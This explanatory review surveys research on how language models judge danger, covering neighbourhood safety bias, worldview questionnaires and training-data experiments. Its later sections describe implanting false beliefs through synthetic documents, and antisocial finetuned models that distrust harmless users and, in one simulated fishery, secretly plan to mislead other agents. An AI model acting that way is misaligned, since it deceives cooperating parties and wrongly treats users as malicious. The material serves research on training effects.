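Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate how safe it is to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods (77 in Chicago and 109 in Los Angeles), from 1 (extremely dangerous) to 10 (extremely safe). They calculated each rating by averaging all ten numbers, weighted by token probability, rather than using the single number the model wrote. For example, if a model gave 6 a probability of 70% and 5 a probability of 30%, its rating was 5.7.

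The prompts identified each neighbourhood by its name, by its latitude and longitude, or by both. In Chicago, six of the seven models, all except GPT-4o, gave almost the same rating to every set of coordinates, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points or less. When the prompt gave the name, the standard deviation was between 0.2 and 1.7 points. The ratings therefore came mainly from what the models associated with a name.

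Nguyen and Lin then compared the ratings with violent crime rates per 1,000 residents from police records. They call the result calibration, but in this report's terms it is rank agreement. A negative correlation means a model rated high-crime neighbourhoods as less safe. The last column of the table shows a separate test in Los Angeles.

| Model | Correlation with crime, Chicago | Correlation with crime, Los Angeles | Rating gap in matched pairs (points) |
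|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.58 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.38 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.51 | −0.38 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.65 | −0.57 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.80 | −0.73 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.78 | −0.70 | −2.30 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 ranked the neighbourhoods fairly well. Every model except Qwen2.5 7B in Los Angeles did clearly better than chance.

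The models also gave lower ratings to Chicago neighbourhoods with more Black residents. But the share of Black residents and the violent crime rate correlate at 0.75 in Chicago, so a model that responded only to crime would produce much the same pattern. In Los Angeles, the share of Hispanic residents ranges from 4% to 92% and is much less closely tied to crime, so the effect of ethnicity on ratings can be separated from the effect of crime.

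Nguyen and Lin paired neighbourhoods where at least half the residents were Hispanic with neighbourhoods where at most a quarter were. They used a program to choose the pairs that made the total difference in crime rates as small as possible, then dropped any pair whose rates differed by more than half a standard deviation. In the 28 remaining pairs, the average difference was about 9 violent crimes per 1,000 residents, counted over several years.

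All seven models gave the neighbourhood with more Hispanic residents a lower rating on average. When the prompts contained only coordinates, the gap disappeared for six models and shrank to 0.34 points for GPT-4o. The same method produced only eight pairs in Chicago, too few for a clear result.

The pairs match on crime but not on income, and a poor area may seem less safe than a rich one with the same crime rate. Nguyen and Lin therefore also ran a regression that controlled for both. It predicts that if two Los Angeles neighbourhoods have the same crime rate and average income, but one is 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini will rate the second 1.14 points lower and DeepSeek V4 will rate it 1.35 points lower. Nguyen and Lin attribute GPT-4o-mini's gap purely to who lives there, which goes too far, because other differences, such as street lighting or the number of people about at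 night, could account for some of it.

Police records are also an imperfect standard. They omit crimes that nobody reports, and they include violence between partners at home, which has little to do with the safety of walking at night. If residents of Hispanic neighbourhoods report fewer crimes, those neighbourhoods may be less safe than other areas with the same recorded crime. Nguyen and Lin partly addressed this by looking at homicides, which police nearly always record. In Los Angeles, all seven models gave lower ratings where the homicide rate was higher. They did not do so where police recorded more trespassing and similar offences, whose recorded numbers depend more on where officers patrol. This makes it unlikely that the models had only learned where the police are most active.

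### How often a neighbourhood appears in text

A model might rate some neighbourhoods as more dangerous because people write about them more. To test this, Nguyen and Lin counted how often each neighbourhood's name appeared in Dolma, an open corpus, and collected its Wikipedia page views for 2023. Adding both figures to the regression did not reduce the effect of Hispanic share for any model. For GPT-4o-mini, the effect changed from −0.62 to −0.63. In Los Angeles, mentions had almost no correlation with the share of Hispanic residents (−0.02), so they could not have explained the gap.

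This rules out a name's frequency as the cause, but the cause could still be what the text says. A mention in a restaurant review counts the same as one in a report of a shooting. A better test of skewed coverage would divide the number of passages about violence in each neighbourhood by the number of violent crimes there. If that rate were higher in Hispanic neighbourhoods, a model that copied the proportions of its text would rate them as less safe than they are. For most of the seven models, Dolma is also only a stand-in for training data that the developers have not released.

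A model could also pick up the bias from people's opinions, even if its training data contained no crime reports. Nguyen and Lin cite a study by Lincoln Quillian and Devah Pager, which found that residents of Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore perceived more crime in neighbourhoods with more young Black men, after accounting for actual crime. If residents share these beliefs on forums and in advice to newcomers, a model trained on their posts will learn them along with any facts.

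The bias was larger in models that knew more about Los Angeles. Nguyen and Lin tested whether each of the seven models could say which part of the city a neighbourhood was in. The better a model did on this test, the more strongly its ratings fell as a neighbourhood's Hispanic share rose (a correlation of −0.94). Part of this relationship is automatic, because a model that can hardly tell neighbourhoods apart gives them all similar ratings and so can't show much accuracy or much bias. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 showed the most accuracy and the most bias. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the hope that larger models will correct the distortions in their text.

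### When the prompt states the crime level

If a neighbourhood's name lowered the rating only because the model inferred a high crime rate from it, stating the crime level should remove the effect. Nguyen and Lin tested this with GPT-4o-mini by adding the neighbourhood's true position in the city's crime ranking to each prompt. They measured how much the name changed each neighbourhood's rating compared with coordinates alone, then correlated that change with the share of Black or Hispanic residents. Adding the ranking weakened the correlation from −0.50 to −0.33 in Chicago but strengthened it from −0.59 to −0.68 in Los Angeles.

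In another test, GPT-4o-mini rated neighbourhoods that had been assigned to the wrong city, such as Chicago's Englewood described as part of Los Angeles. The new ratings had a correlation of 0.89 with the originals, so the model was evidently responding to the name and largely ignoring the stated location.

Both results suggest that a model's safety rating on a ten-point scale reflects more than its estimate of crime. The evidence is limited because Nguyen and Lin ran these two tests on only one small model, from 2024. A position in a ranking is also less informative than a rate, because a model told that an area has more crime than 60% of the city still has to estimate how dangerous that is.

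### Why this is misdirected caution

Suppose a model gives two neighbourhoods with the same crime rate safety ratings of 7 and 5. The ratings are inconsistent, but we can't tell whether the first is too high or the second too low. If the model had rated every neighbourhood in Los Angeles two points lower, the rank agreement, the gaps in the matched pairs and the regression results would have stayed the same. The study therefore shows that the models rated some neighbourhoods too low relative to others, but not whether they overestimate crime in general.

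The level of a rating doesn't mean much on its own, because it depends on how the question is worded and doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being attacked. When Nguyen and Lin varied the wording, GPT-4o-mini gave Englewood 3 on the scale from 1 to 10, but 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is equivalent to 4.6 on the first scale.

For someone choosing where to live, errors that vary with who lives in a place may matter more than a general overestimate of danger, because they are harder to allow for. A person who knows that a chatbot overestimates danger everywhere can adjust for it.

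### Whether the world is safe

Answers to questions about the whole world are even harder to check against official statistics. The psychologist Jeremy Clifton and his colleagues study "primal world beliefs", which are very general beliefs, such as that the world is safe or interesting. In their short questionnaire, the 18-item Primals Inventory, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "On the whole, the world is a dangerous place". Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, with scores reversed where necessary so that a higher score always means a more positive view. The items form three scales, Safe, Enticing and Alive. A fourth scale, Good, combines all the Safe and Enticing items with two of the Alive items.

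Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave the questionnaire to eight models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Each model answered every item ten times, in separate conversations. The researchers compared the results with answers from 5,171 mostly American volunteers in an earlier study.

As a group, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano had the lowest scores on Good and Safe, while Claude Opus 5 was close to the human mean on both. The low scores resemble Gerbner's mean world, though the largest gap was on Alive, which has little to do with danger. Its items include "The universe needs me for something important", and a chatbot that rejects this claim isn't expressing a negative view of the world. Two Alive items also count towards Good.

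The Safe scale is more relevant, although some of its items are hard to agree with if taken literally. One item is that most things and situations are "harmless and totally safe". People may read this as a question about their general mood, while a model that has learned to avoid overstatement may disagree because of the word "totally".

The same eight models also answered a second questionnaire, with 42 questions about philosophy and society. They all described political and economic systems as unjust, but chose the answer that life is worth affirming over the answer that people can only endure it.

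### Before and after post-training

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also compared Meta's Llama 3.1 70B before and after post-training. The pretrained version scored within one standard deviation of the human mean on every scale except Enticing, where it was slightly below that range. After post-training, the Enticing score was about the same, but the other three had dropped below the range.

The pretrained and post-trained versions learned from the same corpus. If the murders and wars in that text had made the model rate the world darkly, the pretrained version should have done so too. Its scores were ordinary, which suggests that the darker ratings came from post-training.

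Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that models may come to treat the world as less safe because developers train them to look for potential harm in all kinds of requests. They cite a supporting study by Junsol Kim and colleagues. When Kim's team blocked the internal activity that leads smaller Llama and Gemma models to refuse requests, the models' answers to surveys about beliefs moved closer to people's.

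However, a comparison of one pair of models is limited evidence. Meta's post-training included several methods, and the comparison can't show which of them changed the answers. Other developers use different methods, which may have different effects. In Cho and Koshiyama's tests of optimism, for example, post-training moved the scores of Llama and Qwen models in opposite directions. The two Llama versions also received the questions in different formats. The pretrained version isn't set up for chat, so it received each item as a plain transcript of a conversation.

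A score within the human range doesn't show that the pretrained version understood the questions. The table compares the human figures with those of an imaginary respondent who answers "agree" to every item. The figure for Good depends on which two Alive items it includes.

| Scale | Human mean | Human range | Answering "agree" to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3.35 | 2.62 to 4.08 | 2.6 or 2.8 |
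| Safe | 2.88 | 1.97 to 3.79 | 2.5 |
| Enticing | 3.83 | 3.06 to 4.60 | 2.7 |
| Alive | 3.01 | 1.86 to 4.16 | 3.4 |

On the Safe scale, three items describe the world as safe and three describe it as dangerous or getting worse. Agreeing with all six gives a score in the middle, where most people also score. The imaginary respondent falls within the human range on Safe and Alive and below it on Enticing, as the pretrained Llama did. Answering at random would average 2.5 on every scale, which is also within the human range for Safe.

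The difference between the pretrained and post-trained versions has two possible explanations. Post-training may have given the model a darker view of the world. Or the model may have absorbed that view from its pretraining text, but been unable to express it in a questionnaire until post-training taught it to answer consistently. Only the first explanation would rule out the pretraining text as the source of that view. To decide between the two, researchers could check whether the pretrained model agreed both that the world is safe and that it is dangerous.

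### The dangerous-world scales in AuAu

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), another questionnaire study, gives some idea of how pretrained models respond to such items. It tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, using 15 questionnaires that psychologists developed for people. Two of these measure belief in a dangerous world, which many psychologists consider a cause of authoritarian attitudes. One item is the claim that "chaos and anarchy could erupt around us" any day now.

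The appendices of AuAu report how consistently models answered these two questionnaires, but not how strongly the models agreed with the items. So the study can't show whether models rate the world as more dangerous than people do.

It does include four versions of Olmo 3 7B, one pretrained and three from successive stages of post-training. Each version answered every item ten times. On the first dangerous-world questionnaire, which has five answer options, the pretrained version gave its most common answer 43% of the time on average. Random choice would give about 38%, because in ten tries some answers come up more often than others by luck. The final version gave its most common answer 92% of the time. The pretrained version's answers therefore reflected hardly any stable position on how dangerous the world is. Llama 3.1 70B is ten times larger and may well answer more consistently, but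 the Olmo result makes the second explanation for Llama's change a serious one.

The authoritarianism results for Olmo 3 also show that the apparent effect of post-training can depend on the question format. The table gives the share of answers that supported harming people when the authorities approve of it. In one test the models chose from a list of options, and in the other they answered in their own words and other models judged the answers.

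| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Multiple choice (%) | Free answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 50 | 12 |
| After the first stage of post-training | 60 | 1 |
| After the second stage | 51 | 0 |
| Final | 60 | 0 |

Choosing options at random would give 45%. After post-training, the model scored as somewhat more authoritarian on the multiple-choice test but less authoritarian in its free answers. The margins of error are wide, so neither change is certain. Still, a study that used only one format could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about what post-training does.

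### Do questionnaires for people work on models?

The two dangerous-world questionnaires in AuAu contain nearly the same ten statements, half of which say the world is dangerous and half that it isn't. Yet in the multiple-choice test, one had an internal consistency of 0.89, well above the usual minimum of 0.7, while the other had −0.20. Einwiller and colleagues call this surprising.

The scoring probably explains it. Einwiller and colleagues list the first questionnaire as having no reversed items, so they seem to have counted agreement with any statement, even one that denies danger, as belief in a dangerous world. For the second, they reversed the scoring of the five reassuring statements. If one model agreed with all ten statements and another disagreed with all ten, then without reversal the first would score high on every item and the second low on every item, which would look perfectly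 consistent. With reversal, each model would score high on half the items and low on the other half, and the consistency would disappear.

If this is right, the models differed more in how readily they agreed with any statement than in how dangerous they considered the world. The high figure for the first questionnaire, which on its own suggests quality, would then indicate a problem. Cho and Koshiyama's models similarly gave too much probability to whichever outcome a question mentioned.

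The Primals Inventory's Safe scale is better protected because half of its items are reversed, so a model can't get a very low score by agreeing or disagreeing with everything. Lopez-Sola and colleagues also found that scores varied less between runs of the same model than between models. When they reworded all 18 items, the new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones and differed by only 0.15 points on average. The post-trained models therefore have a stable tendency to score low on the Safe scale, and it doesn't depend on the items' exact wording.

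This tendency depends on what comes before the question. A 171-word prompt about mindfulness and care for others raised the average Safe score. Letting two copies of a model talk freely for 60 messages before the questionnaire also raised it, and moved the model's scores on all four scales closer to people's. Telling a model that it was a philosopher made no difference. A user who asks about danger at the end of a long chat might therefore get a more optimistic answer than a researcher who opens with the question.

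Stable answers to a questionnaire may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere. Einwiller and colleagues compared questionnaire results with what the models wrote in response to 1,000 realistic requests, such as drafting a policy statement. Across 14 models, the multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.01 with the share of texts that were authoritarian. For free answers the correlation was 0.65, but with so few models the true figure could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.91. Nobody seems to have run the same check for beliefs about danger, so for now a low Safe score is weak evidence that a model will give fearful advice.

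### Whether a darker answer means a higher estimate

Some of the dangerous-world statements are about how common crime is. One is that a person's chances of being robbed or murdered keep rising, and another is that there is probably no more street crime than there ever was. Crime statistics can show whether these are true. Other statements are broader judgements, such as that most people are fundamentally good. The total score combines both kinds, so a high score could come from a mistaken belief about crime trends or from a low opinion of people.

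Research has never clearly shown that television viewers' fearful attitudes come from high estimates of crime, and the evidence for such a link in models is no better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings still varied with neighbourhood names when the prompt stated the crime level, which suggests that a model's danger ratings can be partly independent of the information it has about crime. A model could also give the correct murder rate but still agree that the world is dangerous, because it treats failing to warn someone as worse than a false alarm.

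Researchers could test whether a model's Safe score is linked to its estimates of how common harm is without training the model. A long conversation raises the Safe score, so they could ask for the rates of several crimes, and of equally common harmless events, before and after such a conversation. If the score rose but the estimates stayed the same, the two would be largely separate. If only the estimates for crimes fell, the questionnaire would be measuring something close to a tendency to overestimate harm specifically. Neither result would show where the model's view came from. To find that out, researchers would have to train the model on chosen documents, then repeat the questionnaire and the questions about rates.

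## Experiments that change what a model is trained on

Researchers have to change the training text to find out whether it causes a model's errors, because finished commercial models also differ in size, filtering and post-training. They can train copies of one model in the same way on different text, then ask each copy the same questions. If the answers differ more between copies trained on different text than between copies trained on the same text, the text is the cause.

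### Models trained on one news outlet

In an early experiment of this kind, Chu and colleagues built "media-diet models" in 2023. They trained copies of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on a week of coronavirus articles from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. They then gave the copies sentences based on survey questions, with a word missing, such as one about whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary". Scores based on the copies' probabilities for such words had a correlation of 0.46 with the answers of people who relied on the same outlet, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra articles.

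The copies started out identical, so the articles must have changed their answers. But news outlets differ in which events they cover, how often they cover them and what opinions they print, and this experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

### Implanting a claim with artificial documents

Synthetic-document finetuning gives researchers more control. They choose a claim about the world and have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook chapters, forum threads and other documents in which the claim is true. Then they train another model on those documents in the same way as in pretraining.

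*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how firmly this method implants 24 false claims. For each claim, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained copies generally applied the false claims in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven, and in rough calculations that depended on the claim only indirectly. Their answers mostly remained consistent with the claims even after several turns of counterarguments generated by another model.

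Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A copy trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Few other facts contradict a false burglary rate, so it is more like the baking temperature than the law of gravity, and synthetic documents could probably implant it.

### Four accounts of why people use chatbots

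In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used this method to change what a model had read about people's motives. They started with 1,625 scenarios based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports of how people use AI assistants. Each scenario combined a field, a role and a task, such as a brand strategist in marketing who wants a competitor analysis.

For each scenario, Google's Gemma 4 model wrote several sets of four matching documents. The documents in a set had the same task, format and named people, but each gave the user a different motive. In one set, the user was a strategist who wanted, depending on the document, to help a struggling cooperative of artisans, earn a promotion, get the analysis finished, or manipulate a competitor's clients into breaking their contracts. The researchers call these motives prosocial, self-advancing, task-instrumental and antisocial. Every document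 also presented its motive as the predominant one among all users of AI assistants, either as a research finding or as common knowledge.

Each of the four corpora contained 12,358 training documents, or about 11 million words. Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-32B on each corpus, each with a different random seed, to see how much the results varied by chance. They then repeated the experiment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct.

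A document about exploitative users usually describes an AI assistant helping them, so a model might learn that assistants behave badly rather than that people do. To check this, the researchers produced a second antisocial corpus, using instructions and filters meant to keep out descriptions of the assistant's behaviour, though a few got through. They also trained copies on existing text about misbehaving AI systems. The table shows the results for Qwen.

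| Measure | Original model | Antisocial | Antisocial, assistant's behaviour left out | Misbehaving AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the claim that exploitation predominates (%) | 6.7 | 97.8 | 100 | 7.8 |
| Probability that exploitation predominates (%) | 4.6 | 67.9 | 64.8 | 5.1 |
| Trust in people (1 to 5) | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Trust in users of AI assistants (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |
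| Alignment rating of answers (0 to 100) | 84 | 23 | 30 | 85 |

The endorsement figures come from multiple-choice questions about why people mostly use AI assistants. Some questions had four options. Others offered only the claim about exploitation and the claim that no single motive predominates. Random guessing would pick the exploitation claim about 42% of the time, so the original model clearly rejected it. The antisocial copies accepted it almost every time. In the OLMo replication, every copy endorsed its own corpus's claim on every question in the two formats that Kumar and colleagues report in full.

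The 67.9% in the second row is the probability the model gave to exploitation being the most common motive, not a share of users. A model could be 68% sure that exploitation is the most common motive and still estimate that it accounts for only 30% of requests.

Kumar and colleagues also asked the copies to estimate the shares directly, both for ordinary requests in general and for each of twelve narrower contexts. Of the study's questions, these come closest to asking for a base rate. The copies' estimates moved towards the motive in their own training documents. The estimates still differed after a message told the copies that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. There is less evidence from OLMo on this point, because one of the three antisocial copies gave no usable answers until it received that message.

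### From chatbot users to the whole world

The documents described users of AI assistants, but the training also changed answers about people and the world in general. Trust in people fell from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point scale. On the full 99-item Primals Inventory, prosocial training raised Qwen's Good and Safe scores above the original model's, and antisocial training lowered them. OLMo showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with an average Safe score of 2.5 after prosocial training and 1.4 after antisocial training, on a scale from 0 to 5.

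Text can therefore change a model's second-order judgements, including those about matters the text doesn't discuss. Gerbner expected television to have a similar effect. But Kumar and colleagues didn't ask the copies to estimate rates of crime or accidents, so nobody knows whether those estimates would have risen as the Safe scores fell.

The antisocial copies also misjudged individual requests. The researchers used a collection of tasks, each with harmless, malicious and ambiguous versions. The antisocial copies of Qwen attributed negative intent to 78% of the harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the original model and the other trained copies. For ambiguous requests, the figures were 99% and at most 23%.

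A false base rate doesn't seem to fully explain this error. Someone convinced that most users are exploitative would reasonably suspect a user whose request reveals nothing either way, but should become less suspicious after seeing evidence of that user's good intent. When the researchers showed the models five earlier requests from the same user, the other trained copies attributed negative intent to ambiguous requests 26 to 29 percentage points more often after a bad history than after a good one, while the antisocial copies did so equally often after either.

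A trust game showed that the distrust was specific to people rather than a response to risk in general. The model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples, and the other player may return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which the other player returned little, the antisocial copies of Qwen sent a person $0.08 on average. When a random device with the same record decided how much to return, they sent $7.19. The original Qwen sent the person and the device similar amounts ($3.93 and $3.64). Antisocial OLMo also sent more to the device, but the difference was smaller ($3.50 compared with $1.50).

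### A different picture of people or a different character?

The antisocial training may have changed how the copies behaved as well as what they expected of users. Their answers to open-ended questions got much lower alignment ratings, as the table shows, and they helped more with malicious requests than the original model did. In a simulated fishery with five agents, one antisocial copy among four ordinary ones caused the fish stock to collapse in all 15 runs, after planning in private notes to mislead the others. A model that has taken on a manipulative character might attribute bad motives to users because such a character would, not because it estimates that bad motives are common.

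Kumar and colleagues tested this by adjusting the models' internal activity along patterns linked to characters such as "saboteur" and "caregiver". The adjustment barely changed which claims the models endorsed or how much money they sent. The researchers acknowledge that a change of character could still be part of the explanation. The copies trained on text about misbehaving AI don't settle the question either. Their alignment rating stayed at 85, so they never acquired the bad character whose effects the researchers wanted to measure.

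The difference matters for estimates of harm, because accurate statistics might correct a model's estimates but not its character.

### How much text it takes

In another test, Kumar and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 100% of a corpus of ordinary web text with antisocial documents, keeping the total amount of training the same. Copies trained on web text alone endorsed the claim about exploitation 13.3% of the time. When 1% of the text was antisocial, they endorsed it 64.4% of the time. That 1% was only about 130 different documents, each used about three times in training. When the antisocial documents came from the corpus that left out the assistant's behaviour, copies trained with 1% also endorsed the claim 64.4% of the time.

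This doesn't show that crime stories making up 1% of a pretraining corpus would distort a model's estimate of crime. The whole mixture contained about 14 million tokens, whereas pretraining corpora contain hundreds of billions or more. The antisocial documents also came after all the model's earlier training, which probably gave them more influence than they would have had if scattered through pretraining.

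The documents' share of the text on their subject may matter more than their share of the whole corpus. Ordinary web pages rarely discuss what motivates most users of AI assistants, so the corpus probably contained little that contradicted the 130 documents. Crime stories, by contrast, appear in the same corpus as crime statistics. A closer test would mix documents that give a false burglary rate with documents that give the true one, and vary the number of each.

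### Misfortune that was nobody's fault

The antisocial documents were unpleasant to read as well as critical of users. To test whether tone alone could explain the results, Kumar and colleagues wrote two more corpora, one about misfortune and one about good fortune. For example, a late frost killed every bud in a vineyard in one version of an event, and missed the vineyard by a hundred metres of altitude in the other. The documents, which included diaries, letters and local newspaper features, were all full of emotion. Another model checked that nobody in them had caused or relieved the misfortune. The misfortune corpus contained 8,432 training documents and the fortune corpus 8,654.

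The misfortune model endorsed the claims about AI users roughly as often as the original model did, and rarely attributed negative intent to harmless requests. This is evidence that the antisocial results came from what the documents claimed rather than from gloomy text alone, though the researchers trained only one copy of Qwen and one of OLMo on each of these corpora.

The misfortune corpus is more like a skewed training corpus than the antisocial one is, because it describes thousands of harmful events without stating how common they are. But the researchers asked the resulting model about AI users, not about frosts, illnesses or accidents, and they report no Safe scores for it. Its answers on "safety" were about why developers give AI systems safety training, not about how safe the world is. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training on accounts of misfortune makes a model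 overestimate how common misfortune is.

In the trust game, the misfortune model seemed to behave more cautiously without making a gloomier forecast. It sent $2.50 of its $10, compared with $3.50 for the original model and $3.40 for the fortune model, but predicted about the same return as the original model. Similarly, in Jamieson and Romer's television data, fear rose with violence on screen but beliefs about local crime did not. With a single copy, however, the one-dollar difference in the trust game could be due to chance.

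### Asserted rates and counted cases

*Social Priors* is limited as evidence about skewed text mainly because its documents state how common exploitation is. Gemma wrote the antisocial corpus from a description that calls exploitation "the central regularity of assistant use, not a marginal or aspirational one". If a model learns this claim by reading it thousands of times, its error comes from false statements in the training data, not from treating a skewed sample as representative.

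News coverage of crime misleads in a different way. A newspaper might print a thousand accurate reports of burglaries without claiming that most homes are burgled. A reader who concludes from them that burglary is common has forgotten that nobody writes about the homes where nothing happened. Learning a rate from individual cases, rather than reading a stated one, requires adding up evidence from many documents. Getting that rate right also requires allowing for the cases that nobody reported.

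The antisocial documents contained both the general claim and individual cases, such as the strategist who manipulates clients, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the cases contributed. To find out, researchers could write one corpus with only the general claim and another with only cases. The corpus of cases could describe antisocial users in 80% of its documents and harmless users in the rest, without stating which was more common.

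### Training on cases alone

Models can learn a rate from individual cases, at least in simple conditions. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict single flips of imaginary coins. No training document stated how often a coin landed heads. The researchers then asked the models about the coins' biases, including whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time.

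The models' answers weren't very accurate, but models trained on an 80% coin consistently gave the 80% answer a higher probability than models trained on a 70% coin. The researchers could tell from these probabilities which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4.

They calculate that telling the two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. By similar arithmetic, telling a yearly risk of 1% from one of 2% takes nearly 1,000 cases. Real text is also much messier than a list of flips. When Plečko and colleagues trained small models on 5,000 life stories that reflected true rates of illness and drug use, the models' estimates didn't consistently improve. By contrast, about 130 documents asserting a claim were enough to change most of Qwen's answers. The models and questions were too different for a strict comparison, but models seem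 to learn a stated rate much more easily than one they have to work out by counting cases.

The coin experiment also had no reporting bias, because the training data included heads and tails in their true proportions. If the text instead reported every head from a fair coin but only one tail in four, heads would make up 80% of the reported flips. A model that copied the reported frequencies would estimate the chance of heads at 80%, while one that corrected for the missing tails would estimate it at 50%. Nobody seems to have run this version, though it would be cheap. Researchers could also add a few documents that explain the reporting rule, to see whether the model uses them.

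Other experiments have varied how often something appears in training text, though not to study harm. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* tested models on questions that compare two entities.

Early in training, the models in this 2026 study were usually right only when the correct answer was the entity that appeared much more often in the training text. The researchers varied how often the entities appeared and traced this bias to natural text, where a few names are very common and most are rare. The bias weakened with further training but never disappeared. If the same holds for causes of death, a model asked whether homicide or diabetes kills more people would lean towards homicide, and more training would reduce the error without removing it.

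*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) varied the proportion of true and false answers in the training text of very small models. When the false answers all followed one consistent pattern, the models favored whichever kind was more common. They gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 53% of cases when half of the training answers were false, 72% when 60% were false, and 90% when 80% were false. Because these figures only count how often the false answer was more probable, they don't mean that the models exaggerated the proportions in the text.

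When the false answers were random errors, the models still preferred the correct answer in about 60% of cases, even with nine false answers for every true one. This could simply be because each particular wrong answer was rare. Heavy coverage of murder is more like the consistent pattern, because it skews every newspaper in the same direction, so its effects are unlikely to cancel out.

To test directly how stories about a harm affect a model's estimate of how common it is, researchers would need to change the number of those stories in realistic text and leave everything else alone. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a method for editing pretraining documents to study their effect on a model. In one study, the researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, to learn how such pairings lead to gender bias. A similar experiment on burglary could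 remove or duplicate the stories about it but keep every table and survey, continue training the model, and then ask it for the burglary rate. Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with an equally rare harmless event, to check whether any error was specific to harm.

### Attitudes that no document states

A model may be able to absorb an attitude from cases without counting anything. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable or unlovable. At most 1.2% of the reactions contained words naming the belief.

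The models then answered a questionnaire about other situations and other kinds of response, such as coping or memory. They chose the answers that fitted the belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17% before training. Models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, even when they could answer correctly.

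By analogy, a corpus full of frightened characters might make a model rate the world as dangerous without changing its estimates of how common danger is. But Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, and they trained the models to produce the reactions as their own replies, whereas the fears described in pretraining text are mostly other people's.

### Whether models allow for context

A model could resist skewed text by taking into account why a passage exists, for example that it was written as fiction or that an editor chose it because the event was rare. The experiments suggest models do this only partly. When Wu and colleagues presented the same reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the effect on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22 percentage points to 16.5. When they presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet, it fell to 11.

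*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested a more explicit signal by attaching warnings to examples of insecure code. A small model trained on these examples produced insecure code in 77% of its answers, compared with 83% for one trained on the same code without warnings and 17% for one with no extra training. Enkhbayar concludes that models learn what tends to follow a context, not why it appeared there.

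The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. All the percentages are multiples of one thirtieth, so each may rest on only about 30 answers. The model trained on warnings also reproduced the warnings every time it was tested. It had learned to continue text in the style of its examples, which is what its training rewarded. Enkhbayar's test doesn't show what the model would have said if asked whether the code was secure.

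Training a model on more harmful text can help it distinguish that text from harmless text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. Models trained on more 4chan text wrote more toxic text, but their internal activity also separated toxic from harmless text more clearly. When the researchers used that difference to steer the models away from toxicity, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained on none.

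A model might likewise need to read many crime reports to learn how they differ from ordinary life, and post-training could then use that knowledge. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues measured abusive language rather than estimates of frequency. But their results show that a larger share of harmful text in pretraining doesn't always make the finished model worse.
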